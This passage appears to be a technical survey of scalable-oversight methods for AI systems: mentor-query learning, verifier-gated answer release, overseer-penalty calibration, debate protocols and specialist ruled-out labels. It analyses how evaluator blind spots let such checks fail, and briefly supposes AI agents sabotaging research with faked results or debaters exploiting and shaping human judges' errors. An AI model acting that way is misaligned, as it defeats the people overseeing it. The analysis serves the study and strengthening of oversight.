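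These conditions alone are not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm whose query rate falls to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. Such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the cases into many small groups, each with its own right action, and a query about one group reveals nothing about the others. There are far more groups than queries, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

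The result is better when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that policies in the class can answer in every possible combination. Rules of the form "refer the patient if blood pressure is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of one, because no cutoff refers the patient with the lower of two readings but not the patient with the higher. The better result requires that the VC dimension be finite and that cases not cluster too tightly, for example right at the cutoff. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the condition on clustering is unnecessary.

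Suppose k numbers describe each case and all cases stay within a fixed range. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

expected regret: T^(−1/(2k+1))

expected number of queries: T^((4k+1)/(4k+2))

The oversight rate, q, is the number of queries divided by T, and it shrinks like T^(−1/(4k+2)). Both regret and q approach zero as T grows.

The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, occasionally queries the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It also queries whenever no similar past case supports the action it is about to take. The random queries limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the check against past cases limits how much harm each departure can do.

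The query rate may fall very slowly. Halving the bound on q takes 64 times as many cases if one number describes each case, 1,024 times as many with two numbers, and about four million times as many with five. These figures come from an upper bound, so a real agent may need fewer queries.

### A mentor who is wrong in one region

Regret measures the agent's performance against the mentor's, not against the right answer. Suppose an agent decides which patients to send for a scan, and its mentor is a doctor who attributes a racing heart to panic in every patient with a history of anxiety. The agent learns to do the same. Its regret on these patients is zero, even for those who have a blood clot, and it never receives a payoff that could correct this error.

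The theorem's other assumptions do not rule out this doctor. A doctor who gives the same answer throughout a region satisfies local generalization perfectly there, because an answer copied from one patient to the next always matches the one the doctor would give. A simple bias is also easier to learn than careful case-by-case judgement, so the agent can soon stop asking. A falling query rate shows that the agent can predict the doctor, but not that the doctor is right. The theorem excludes random error, because it assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same case.

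To see how much the guarantee protects patients, suppose 4% of them fall in the doctor's blind spot, each patient in the blind spot has a 0.1% chance of irreparable harm, and the doctor is otherwise perfect. The doctor's chance of causing no such harm is 67% over 10,000 patients and 1.8% over 100,000. Over 100,000 patients, an agent certain to cause such harm would therefore have a regret of only 1.8% relative to the doctor.

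Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor is sure to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. They also prove a version of the theorem for the sum of the payoffs, which remains informative in that case. The doctor's risks add up to 4 over 100,000 patients, and with enough patients the agent's total would be hardly any higher than the doctor's.

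In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to settings where each action affects which situations come next. The agent must then earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. Its average regret and query rate still approach zero, but regret is again measured against the mentor. They contrast this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which an agent can eventually outperform a suboptimal mentor. Kosoy's mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. A doctor with a dangerous blind spot does not meet these conditions, so the stronger guarantee does not apply.

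A consistent error can also do more damage than an inconsistent one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated an agent that learned partly from an expert's data. When the expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, the agent learned more slowly, and in the worst case the data did not help. When the mistakes were frequent and all fitted one false picture of the world, the agent did worse than it would have without an expert.

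Information about outcomes can correct a doctor's consistent error, but more queries to the same doctor cannot. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study a system that can buy an expert's prediction and correct it before using it. For example, if a weather model always forecasts temperatures that are too high, the system learns to lower them. On four test datasets, the system had lower costs, including experts' fees, than seven methods that used the predictions unchanged.

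The system can learn these corrections because it sees the true outcome after every round, even when it has not consulted an expert. The proof also assumes that requesting a prediction does not affect the outcome. This is true for weather, but may not be true for patients whose treatment depends on the prediction.

### Releasing answers without review

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) consider organisations that want AI to complete some tasks without human review. One model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the generator revises it using the verifier's feedback. If no answer passes within a set number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. A release rule combines a score threshold with a limit on rounds.

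Before deployment, experts label n answers that the candidate rules would release. Suppose R of these labels concern a particular rule, and the experts find B errors among them. If the rule's error rate were exactly at the organisation's limit, α, the chance of finding so few errors would be:

P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

The method approves the rule if this probability is small enough. With no errors, the probability equals (1 − α)^R, the same expression as in the audit of 299 diagnoses. Because the method tests many rules at once, it applies a stricter standard to each to keep the total risk of approving a bad one at or below δ. It then chooses the approved rule that releases the largest share of answers. If no rule passes, experts handle every task.

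Cho and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released answers is at most α. The proof requires the models to stay the same and new tasks to resemble the pilot tasks, but it needs no assumptions about how the models work internally.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of expert labels. Let Δ be the margin between α and the true error rate of a good rule. Suppose the organisation also has a target for automation, the share of tasks that AI completes without review, and accepts the same risk δ of missing it. Any method that meets both requirements then needs a number of labels at least proportional to:

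log(1/δ) / Δ²

The proof compares two situations in which the AI behaves identically, but its error rate is slightly below α − Δ in one and slightly above α in the other. Only expert labels can distinguish the two, however often the organisation runs the AI. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact form of the bound requires about 360 labels if the true error rate is 3%, and about 1,560 if it is 4%. Cho and Sun's own method needs more labels. In simulations with a 10% limit, it took 600 to reach the automation target reliably with a margin of five percentage points, and 16,300 with a margin of one.

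### The financial case study

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, some of which required figures from several tables. The generator was right 54% of the time in the first round and 89% after ten rounds. With a 5% limit on errors, the average automation rate on 1,000 held-out questions rose from 2.50% with 1,000 labels to 24.17% with 5,000 labels. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

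At both 1,000 and 5,000 labels, these averages combine repetitions of the test that approved nothing with repetitions that all selected the same rule. That rule released only answers that got the verifier's maximum score within ten rounds, which automated 25% of the questions. The test approved it in 3 of 30 repetitions with 1,000 labels and 29 of 30 with 5,000. The rule was already good enough, and the extra labels provided the evidence to approve it.

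The method needed so many labels partly because most of them concerned rules other than the one that passed. Lower score thresholds released far more answers, so at most about 13% of the labels were relevant to the passing rule.

Relying on the verifier without expert labels worked badly. Cho and Sun tried releasing answers after three or five high scores in a row. This either led to error rates of 5.7% to 8.2% or automated no more than 1.3% of questions.

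On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the rule that required the maximum score had an error rate of about 1.5%. Even with 800 labels, the method never approved the rule for a 5% error limit.

### If experts miss some of the errors

Cho and Sun define an error as an answer that fails the expert's standard, so the expert's verdict is correct by definition. This definition is reasonable if an organisation wants AI to meet its experts' standards, but the guarantee can overstate the AI's accuracy if the organisation wants correct answers.

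Suppose experts catch a share s of errors and raise no false alarms. If the true error rate is e, they record errors at a rate of s × e. A certificate that the recorded rate is at most 5% is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 5%/s. To certify that the true rate is at most 5%, the organisation has to test the recorded rate against 5% × s.

| Detection rate, s | True error rate that a certified 5% permits | Recorded rate to test against | Minimum labels if the true error rate is 4% |
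|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1,560 |
| 0.70 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2,260 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 2.5% | 3,200 |
| 0.17 | 29% | 0.85% | 9,550 |

The last column applies Cho and Sun's lower bound with δ = 10%. A rate of 0.70 matches the radiologists in the clinic, and 0.17 matches the testers who approved Claude Code's commands early in a session. Halving s about doubles the number of labels. It halves the margin between the recorded error rate and the limit, which by itself would quadruple the number, but the recorded count also varies less when recorded errors are rarer.

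The correction fails if the organisation overestimates s, which is easy to do here. The verifier has already rejected the errors it could recognise, and the generator has used the verifier's feedback to revise its answers. The errors that reach the experts are therefore likely to be more convincing than average.

A blind spot lowers the limit further, as it does in an ordinary audit. If errors the experts cannot see could make up 2% of released answers, the organisation has to test the recorded rate against 3% × s to certify a true rate of 5%.

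The case study shows how much depends on the labels, which came from a benchmark's answer key instead of working experts. An automatic grader marked 70% of the 84,950 answers as wrong. Cho and Sun then used an AI model to check answers against the original reports, and a researcher settled unclear cases. This changed 45,275 answers from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong, so the share marked wrong fell to 17%. Some mistakes were in the answer key. For a question about Citigroup's pension costs, it omitted two items and gave −$252 million instead of −$198 million.

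Many of these corrections are probably right, but the process could have missed errors in the other direction. If rejected answers were checked more closely than accepted ones, more of the remaining mistakes would be among the accepted answers. The generator, verifier and reviewing model also came from OpenAI and may share some mistakes. Cho and Sun excluded another 377 questions, about 4%, because they could not reliably determine the right answer. A deployed system would still receive such questions, and experts would probably be less reliable on them.

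### Penalising actions that stand out to overseers

Cho and Sun's experts label answers before deployment. In Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, overseers assess the options for every decision. An overseer can be any source of scores, such as a person or a weaker AI model. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, U. One option is always a cautious baseline, a₀, such as referring the patient to a doctor. Each overseer i gives each option a score, qᵢ, and the system adds up how much an action's scores differ from the baseline's:

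penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λ × penalty(a), so a larger λ makes it more cautious. It then observes the loss, ℓ, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 1, and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the system more cautious, and harmless decisions gradually relax it.

Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ, and λ* a value at which the system never chooses a harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that after t decisions:

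average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / t

The second term approaches zero as t grows. The theorem holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, but it assumes that the baseline never causes harm. A referral that delays urgent treatment would violate this assumption. Overman and Bayati note that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

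Whether a finite λ* exists depends on the overseers. Let κ, the overseer margin, be the smallest penalty of any harmful action, and let B be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the baseline. After the penalty, a harmful action's advantage is at most B − λκ. This is zero or less when

λ ≥ B/κ

At that point, no harmful action beats the baseline, and the system chooses the baseline if there is a tie. The threshold B/κ is sufficient but not always necessary, because the most tempting action may be harmless or easy for the overseers to recognise. The following figures assume B = 1, η = 0.1 and λ₀ = 0, and count each harm as a loss of 1:

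| Overseer margin, κ | Sufficient λ | Harms permitted beyond the target rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 201 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 2,001 |
| 0 | No finite value | No limit |

Overseers who can barely distinguish harmful actions from the baseline therefore allow many more harms before the system becomes cautious enough. A larger η speeds up the adjustment, but each harm causes a bigger jump in caution. Overman and Bayati show that their update rule cannot avoid a delay of this order in the worst case.

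Errors in the scores can reduce the margin. If ideal scores would give a margin of κ₀, and the overseers' largest possible errors add up to σ, the sufficient threshold rises to B/(κ₀ − 2σ). With B = 1, κ₀ = 0.5 and three overseers who can each be wrong by up to 0.05, the threshold rises from 2 to 5. If each can be wrong by up to 0.09, κ₀ − 2σ is negative and the formula no longer guarantees a finite threshold.

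Confirmation bias can bring κ close to zero. An overseer who assumes that the AI is right may give a dangerous plan the same score as a referral, and adding more overseers with the same belief would not increase the plan's penalty.

Suppose the target rate of harm is 1%, but for 4% of patients the agent's first choice is a dangerous plan that every overseer scores the same as a referral. The plan's penalty is zero, so the system keeps choosing it however large λ becomes. Each harm raises λ, which makes the system reject sound plans that the overseers score differently from a referral. Eventually, it refers most patients to a doctor but still gives the dangerous plan to the 4%.

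### Observing the harm

The update rule also depends on losses being recorded correctly. If the hospital records only a share s of harms and no false ones, the rule keeps the recorded rate near α, but the true rate can reach α/s. With a 5% target and s = 0.5, the true rate can reach 10%. If the hospital knew s, it could aim for α × s instead, as in Cho and Sun's test.

Overman and Bayati show that if random errors in the recorded losses average out to zero, their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of decisions. If such errors have a spread of 0.5, they add about 1.2 percentage points to the bound after 10,000 decisions, at 95% confidence. Errors that consistently favour one direction can leave a permanent gap.

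The worst case is a blind spot that affects both the scores and the record of harm. If doctors do not recognise a dangerous plan and later attribute the harm to the patient's illness, the system records no loss. It then relaxes its oversight, while the recorded rate stays on target. Patient outcomes that do not depend on the same doctors' judgement would help, but they often arrive late. If harm can take up to 2,000 decisions to appear, the theorem permits up to 2,000 additional harms. These add little to the average harm rate over millions of decisions, but a lot over 10,000.

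Overman and Bayati tested the method in text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and separate calls to the same model identified the violations used to adjust λ. The experiment shows that the rule can track recorded harm, but does not test how well it works when some harm goes unrecorded.

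### Correcting AI labels with human labels

Human evaluators can also serve as the reference for correcting another evaluator. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* uses them to correct an AI judge in its training method, DB-DPO. The AI judge labels the human-labelled examples too. The method calculates the training loss on these examples with each set of labels, then subtracts the difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled dataset. Survey statisticians have used similar corrections since the 1970s.

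On average, the correction works like this:

AI result − (AI result − human result) = human result

Correcting the AI judge with human labels removes the judge's bias but keeps the human bias. Suppose the AI judge prefers a dangerous treatment plan in 70% of comparisons, doctors prefer it in 60%, and a fully informed evaluator would prefer it in 20%. The corrected figure is 60%. If the AI judge had matched the informed evaluator at 20%, the correction would still give 60%, replacing an accurate figure with the doctors' inaccurate one.

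This is less of a problem when the goal is to learn what people prefer, as in this paper, than when a label stands for a fact, such as whether a treatment is safe. A second method in the paper, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer one model's replies to another's. Under the paper's assumptions, its estimate for a fixed model is as precise as the data allow in large samples. But DIPO estimates human preferences, so this precision would not bring the estimate any closer to 20% in this example.

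The human-labelled replies may also come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. The method then gives more weight to human-labelled replies that resemble those in the AI-labelled dataset. If people have labelled few replies of some kind, the correction for that kind depends heavily on those few labels. If people and the AI judge share a bias, their labels hardly differ, so the method makes almost no correction.

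## Protocols for evaluators who are wrong in unknown places

A hospital can allow for its doctors' errors if it knows how many faults they miss or which diseases they fail to recognise, but often it knows neither. One response is to assume that people are wrong on some small share of questions, and to accept only conclusions that would hold whichever questions those are. Another is to ask specialists only whether an answer from their own field is wrong.

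### How debate saves human judgements

The first approach builds on debate theory, which concerns how little a human judge needs to read. Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that a diagnosis is right and writes out every step of its reasoning. A second system, Bob, names one step as wrong, and a doctor checks only that step. If the diagnosis is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so Bob can win by naming it, but Bob cannot win if every step is right.

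In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge reads for a computation of m simple steps, each combining two earlier values. The total is at most log₂ m + 3 bits: log₂ m to learn which step Bob named, one for its result and two for its inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

So much depends on one judgement that an error there can decide the debate. If Bob is trained to win, he would learn to name steps that doctors misjudge. The theory mostly sets this problem aside. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that such analyses treat the human's answers as correct by definition.

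Some versions allow for random variation in the answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an earlier protocol in which the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192d² × log 100 answers, where d is 150 × K, rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors. With K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers for one step. The constants come from a proof, and a real debate might need far fewer. But even 20 million answers would not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

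### Where the safety case sketch needs people to be right

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps doing so while the agent is in use.

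The company would have to show that training has taught the agent to debate well, that good debating leads to mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low once the agent is in use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Whether good debating leads to correct answers depends on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous computation, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every final point. A real debate follows only one path, but skilled debaters should reach the same verdict as M. M gives true answers only if its judges are reliable. These judges are AI models that simulate people, so the company needs one limit on how much people systematically err and another on how far the simulation departs from what people would say.

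Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. To measure systematic errors, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how low the error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they do not think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

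The sketch leaves room for some errors. Suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions and the agent takes 2,000 actions before the company resets it. With a 1% error rate, the company should expect about 20 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage even if all of them serve it. If unnoticed human bias raises the rate to 3%, the company should expect 60, which could be enough. The company also puts the agent's final research paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes them all. This helps against random errors, but if judges systematically misjudge the decisive point, every debate can go wrong in the same way.

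### Letting the opponent overturn answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to debate that needs a weaker assumption about people. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and nobody needs to know which questions those are.

Bob may replace the human's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Alice therefore wins only if its argument holds for every such set.

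This works because, if the assumption holds, the questions the human gets wrong form one of the sets available to Bob. If correct answers lead to the right verdict, Bob could defeat a false claim by replacing the wrong answers with correct ones. Bob does not have to be honest, because correcting the errors is one way to win.

For example, suppose that the AI has diagnosed a panic attack in a patient who actually has a blood clot. There are ten questions a doctor could answer about the case, all equally likely under μ. With ε = 20%, Bob may overturn two answers. Alice's argument uses five of the questions and succeeds if at least three answers support a panic attack. The correct answers support it on only two, and any mistakes the doctor makes favour Alice:

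| Doctor's mistakes | Answers supporting a panic attack | After Bob overturns two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | False claim loses |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | False claim loses |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | False claim wins |

In an ordinary debate, one mistake would have let the false claim win. With Bob's extra power, it takes three, which is more than ε allows.

The rule also makes it harder to establish true claims. Suppose another patient is having a panic attack, and all the correct answers support this. If the doctor makes one mistake on the five questions, Bob can reduce the four supporting answers to two, and the true claim loses. Alice does better with a broader argument, such as one that uses nine questions and needs five supporting answers. That argument can win even if the doctor makes two mistakes and Bob overturns two more answers. An argument that needs every answer to be right fails if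 Bob overturns one.

A loss for Alice therefore does not show that the claim is false. In a comment on the research agenda of AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving suggests the protocol should report uncertainty whenever a permitted set of changes could flip the answer. In the five-question example, the protocol would reach a verdict only if the doctor's answers were unanimous. Irving says this approach still needs a big assumption about humans, though a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased.

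### Which questions the error rate covers

Irving notes that μ could describe either the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters end up asking, and the two can be very different. Doctors might be wrong on only 1% of a million ordinary medical questions, but debaters could learn to draw most of their questions from the 10,000 that doctors get wrong. The low average error rate would then offer no protection in an ordinary debate.

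Bob's power to overturn answers solves this problem in principle, because all 10,000 errors fit within a 1% allowance. But a debate about one patient may involve only a few hundred questions, and Bob could overturn all of them, whether or not the claim is true.

Wei Dai raised a version of this objection in a comment on Irving's proposal. Dai's analogy replaces the human with an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob can overturn all of them. Irving replied to Dai's question about how to set ε, but not to this analogy.

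One solution would be to measure ε separately over the questions in each debate, so that Bob's allowance is in proportion to the argument. However, people would then have to be reliable in every debate, not just on average, and they might not be in a debate about a disease that no doctor recognises.

Bob's choice is also hard to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the software asks Cliff whether Bob may overturn that answer, then resets Cliff so that each reply is independent of the others. To check that Cliff rejects at most a share ε, the software can ask it about random questions from μ, which takes no human time. This works only if μ is known. Cliff may also need to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid that.

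### Choosing a value for ε

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving gave two options. The first, which assumes that μ is known, is to compare ordinary evaluators' answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. If the better team disagrees with the ordinary evaluators on 3% of questions and both are wrong on another 2%, this comparison would put ε at 3% instead of 5%, because it cannot find mistakes that both groups share. The recheck of Humanity's Last Exam had the same limitation.

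The second option is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then reduce it slightly. Irving says this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible while keeping the protocol useful, but provides no evidence that people's errors fall within the chosen ε.

In another comment, Roger Dearnaley argued that a single error rate is too simple, because mistakes depend on fatigue, skill, difficulty and manipulation. But Irving's assumption allows errors to be concentrated in any pattern, so it covers these causes if ε is large enough. However, the debaters may change the error rate. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can slightly bias its reports without affecting the verdict, and that the extra information these reports convey can grow with each round. If a debater used this freedom to influence the judge's later opinions, a value of ε measured beforehand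 could become too low.

### Arguments with a safety margin

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets one debater, Bob, win by showing that his opponent Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. For example, a claim might be true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, one bad paper would overturn the claim, so Bob might otherwise have to check all 50.

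Suppose instead that Alice says two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, Alice must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he will find a miscounted one with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4.

The debate can then move to a claim about that paper, and so on. After three levels, Bob reaches a false final claim with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times gives a 95% chance of finding one, whereas a full tree with 99 sub-claims at each level has 970,299 final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only as a black box.

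This calculation assumes that the human recognises every false final claim. If the human detects only half of them, the number of debates needed rises to 382. If all the false claims lie in a blind spot, no number of debates is enough.

The same example shows how much human error an argument can survive. With two-thirds support, changing a sixth of the sub-claims is enough to remove the majority. If each of those sub-claims also rests on two-thirds support, changing a sixth of the claims below it is enough to overturn it. The share of final answers that must change therefore shrinks with every level:

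| Levels | Two-thirds support at each level | Unanimous support at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.46% | 12.5% |

Dai's worry applies more to some arguments than to others. A broad, shallow argument can hold up despite many errors, but a deep one with modest support at each level can fail even if fewer than one answer in 200 is wrong.

Counting papers can also exaggerate the margin if the papers share a flawed method. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can handle such correlated evidence.

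### Checking a robust argument without a second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes Bob, one of the two AI systems in debate, because debate relies on one of them being truthful. The method applies to ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human answers change. The remaining AI states the human answers its result depends on and proves that the result follows from them.

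If the result is false, the AI must have misreported more than a fraction ε of those answers. The judge can put a random sample of k questions to people and compare their answers with the AI's. The probability that the sample contains no misreported answers is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, the same formula as for a clean audit. With ε = 5% and 95% confidence, 59 questions are enough. If the result depended on every answer, the judge would have to check them all.

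Chen and colleagues treat people's answers as correct, but robustness also limits the effect of human error. If people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in a computation, the result is the same as if every answer were correct. Because this limit applies to each computation separately, it avoids Dai's objection but requires people to be reliable on each task. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote, which helps only if errors are independent.

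In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make these proofs more efficient by returning the AI to a saved state between questions. As long as the AI has no outside memory, its answer to one question then cannot depend on which others the judge has asked. They tested the method on computations with between 256 and about 67 million questions. The judge needed a median of about 76 answers, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

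An image classifier, not a person, answered the questions in this test. By the formula above, 76 checks can give such a strong guarantee only if ε is about 30%. Few arguments based on human judgement are likely to be that robust.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly. The person accepts a claim only if it passes every check in a series. If each check has a 30% chance of exposing a false claim, nine checks reduce the chance of accepting one to 4%. But if a true claim has a 95% chance of passing each check, it has only a 63% chance of passing all nine. Adding checks therefore leads the person to reject more true claims as well as more false ones. The guarantee requires a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers, which nobody can promise for a blind spot.

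### Research on better human answers

These protocols would all work better if evaluators made fewer systematic errors. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether it helps to give confident raters more weight, pool several people's ratings, let raters discuss their views or give them more time. It also asks which questions people should put to a stronger model, and whether they ignore or overuse help from weaker ones.

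The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether to give confident evaluators more weight. In one debate experiment, a confidence-weighted vote did best and discussion did not help. But the pathologists were more confident in mistakes that an AI shared, so weighting by confidence could make some systematic errors worse.

AISI also calls for human trials of prover-estimator debate, the protocol behind the safety case sketch. This protocol had not been tested empirically when the agenda was written. Another proposed experiment would make small changes to the inputs of oversight protocols and see whether the verdicts change, which would directly test whether arguments have the margin that the theory requires.

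### Specialists who only rule out answers

In debate, people judge small parts of a large question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead divides the work by field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The hospital picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is theirs. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong answers because the specialist was chosen at random.

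Now compare an AI model's answers with the ruled-out ones. Let A be the model's accuracy and r the rate at which it picks the ruled-out answer. When the model is right, it never picks that answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). So:

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

With four options and r = 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. The hospital can work this out without knowing the right answer to any question.

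A label that only rules out one answer carries less information than an ordinary label. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the hospital needs 1 + (K − 2)/A of these labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. This is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Random selection is essential. If specialists always ruled out the most tempting wrong answer, and the model chose that answer whenever it was wrong, r would be 30% and the estimate would fall from 70% to 10%. If they ruled out only absurd answers that the model never picks, the estimate would rise to 100%.

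### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama tested the formula on standard multiple-choice exams. They used 300 ruled-out answers per run, or 120 for GPQA, a science exam, and averaged three runs:

| Exam | Options | Accuracy using all the correct answers | Estimate from ruled-out answers | Typical error in one run | Typical error with as many ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
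| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points | 2.4 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points | 4.4 points |
| MATH (multiple choice) | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points | 2.9 points |

The averages are close to the reference figures, but a single run can be far from them. Combining ruled-out answers with ordinary labels gave more precise estimates than ordinary labels alone. On a set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, estimates from ruled-out answers alone were much less precise, as the formula predicts.

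The researchers also used ruled-out answers to guide two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for ways to combine calls to a language model. The resulting systems outperformed manually designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. For each program, the researchers tried both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out answers and the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever worked better, which may overstate the results.

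On GPQA, ADAS scored 47.2% with the raw rate and 42.4% with the calculated accuracy. The paper attributes such differences to extra noise in the calculated figure. But the calculation scales real differences and noise by the same factor, so it cannot change which system ranks first on a given set of results. A more likely explanation is chance or how the search program responds to the numbers.

### When a specialist rules out the right answer

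The researchers generated all of these labels from answer keys, so their simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists sometimes would. Suppose that a share e of the ruled-out answers are actually right, and that the model's accuracy on those questions is a. The model picks the ruled-out answer whenever it is right on them, so:

r = (1 − e − (A − ea)) / (K − 1) + ea

Putting this into the original formula gives:

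estimated accuracy = A + e(1 − Ka)

With four options, a true accuracy of 70% and mistakes in 5% of the ruled-out answers, the results are:

| Model's accuracy where specialists are wrong, a | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 100% | 55% |

The estimate is too high for a model that has learned the specialists' mistakes and too low for one that is more accurate than the specialists. With ordinary labels, the same 5% error rate could shift the estimate by at most five percentage points. Here it can lower the estimate by 15 points, or by 75 points when there are 16 options.

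The share of "yes" answers offers a partial check. With four options and perfect specialists, it should be 25%, because the hospital picks the right specialist a quarter of the time. If 5% of the ruled-out answers are right, the share falls to about 21%, or about 421 "yes" answers in 2,000 questions instead of 500. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But specialists who wrongly claim other fields' cases would add "yes" answers and could hide the shortfall.

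A disease missing from the list of options is harder to notice. Every specialist would correctly say "no", and the model would always be wrong, but it would pick the ruled-out answer only a quarter of the time, so the formula would estimate its accuracy on those cases at 25%. If they made up 4% of all questions, the share of "yes" answers would fall only from 25% to 24%, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 2,000 questions.
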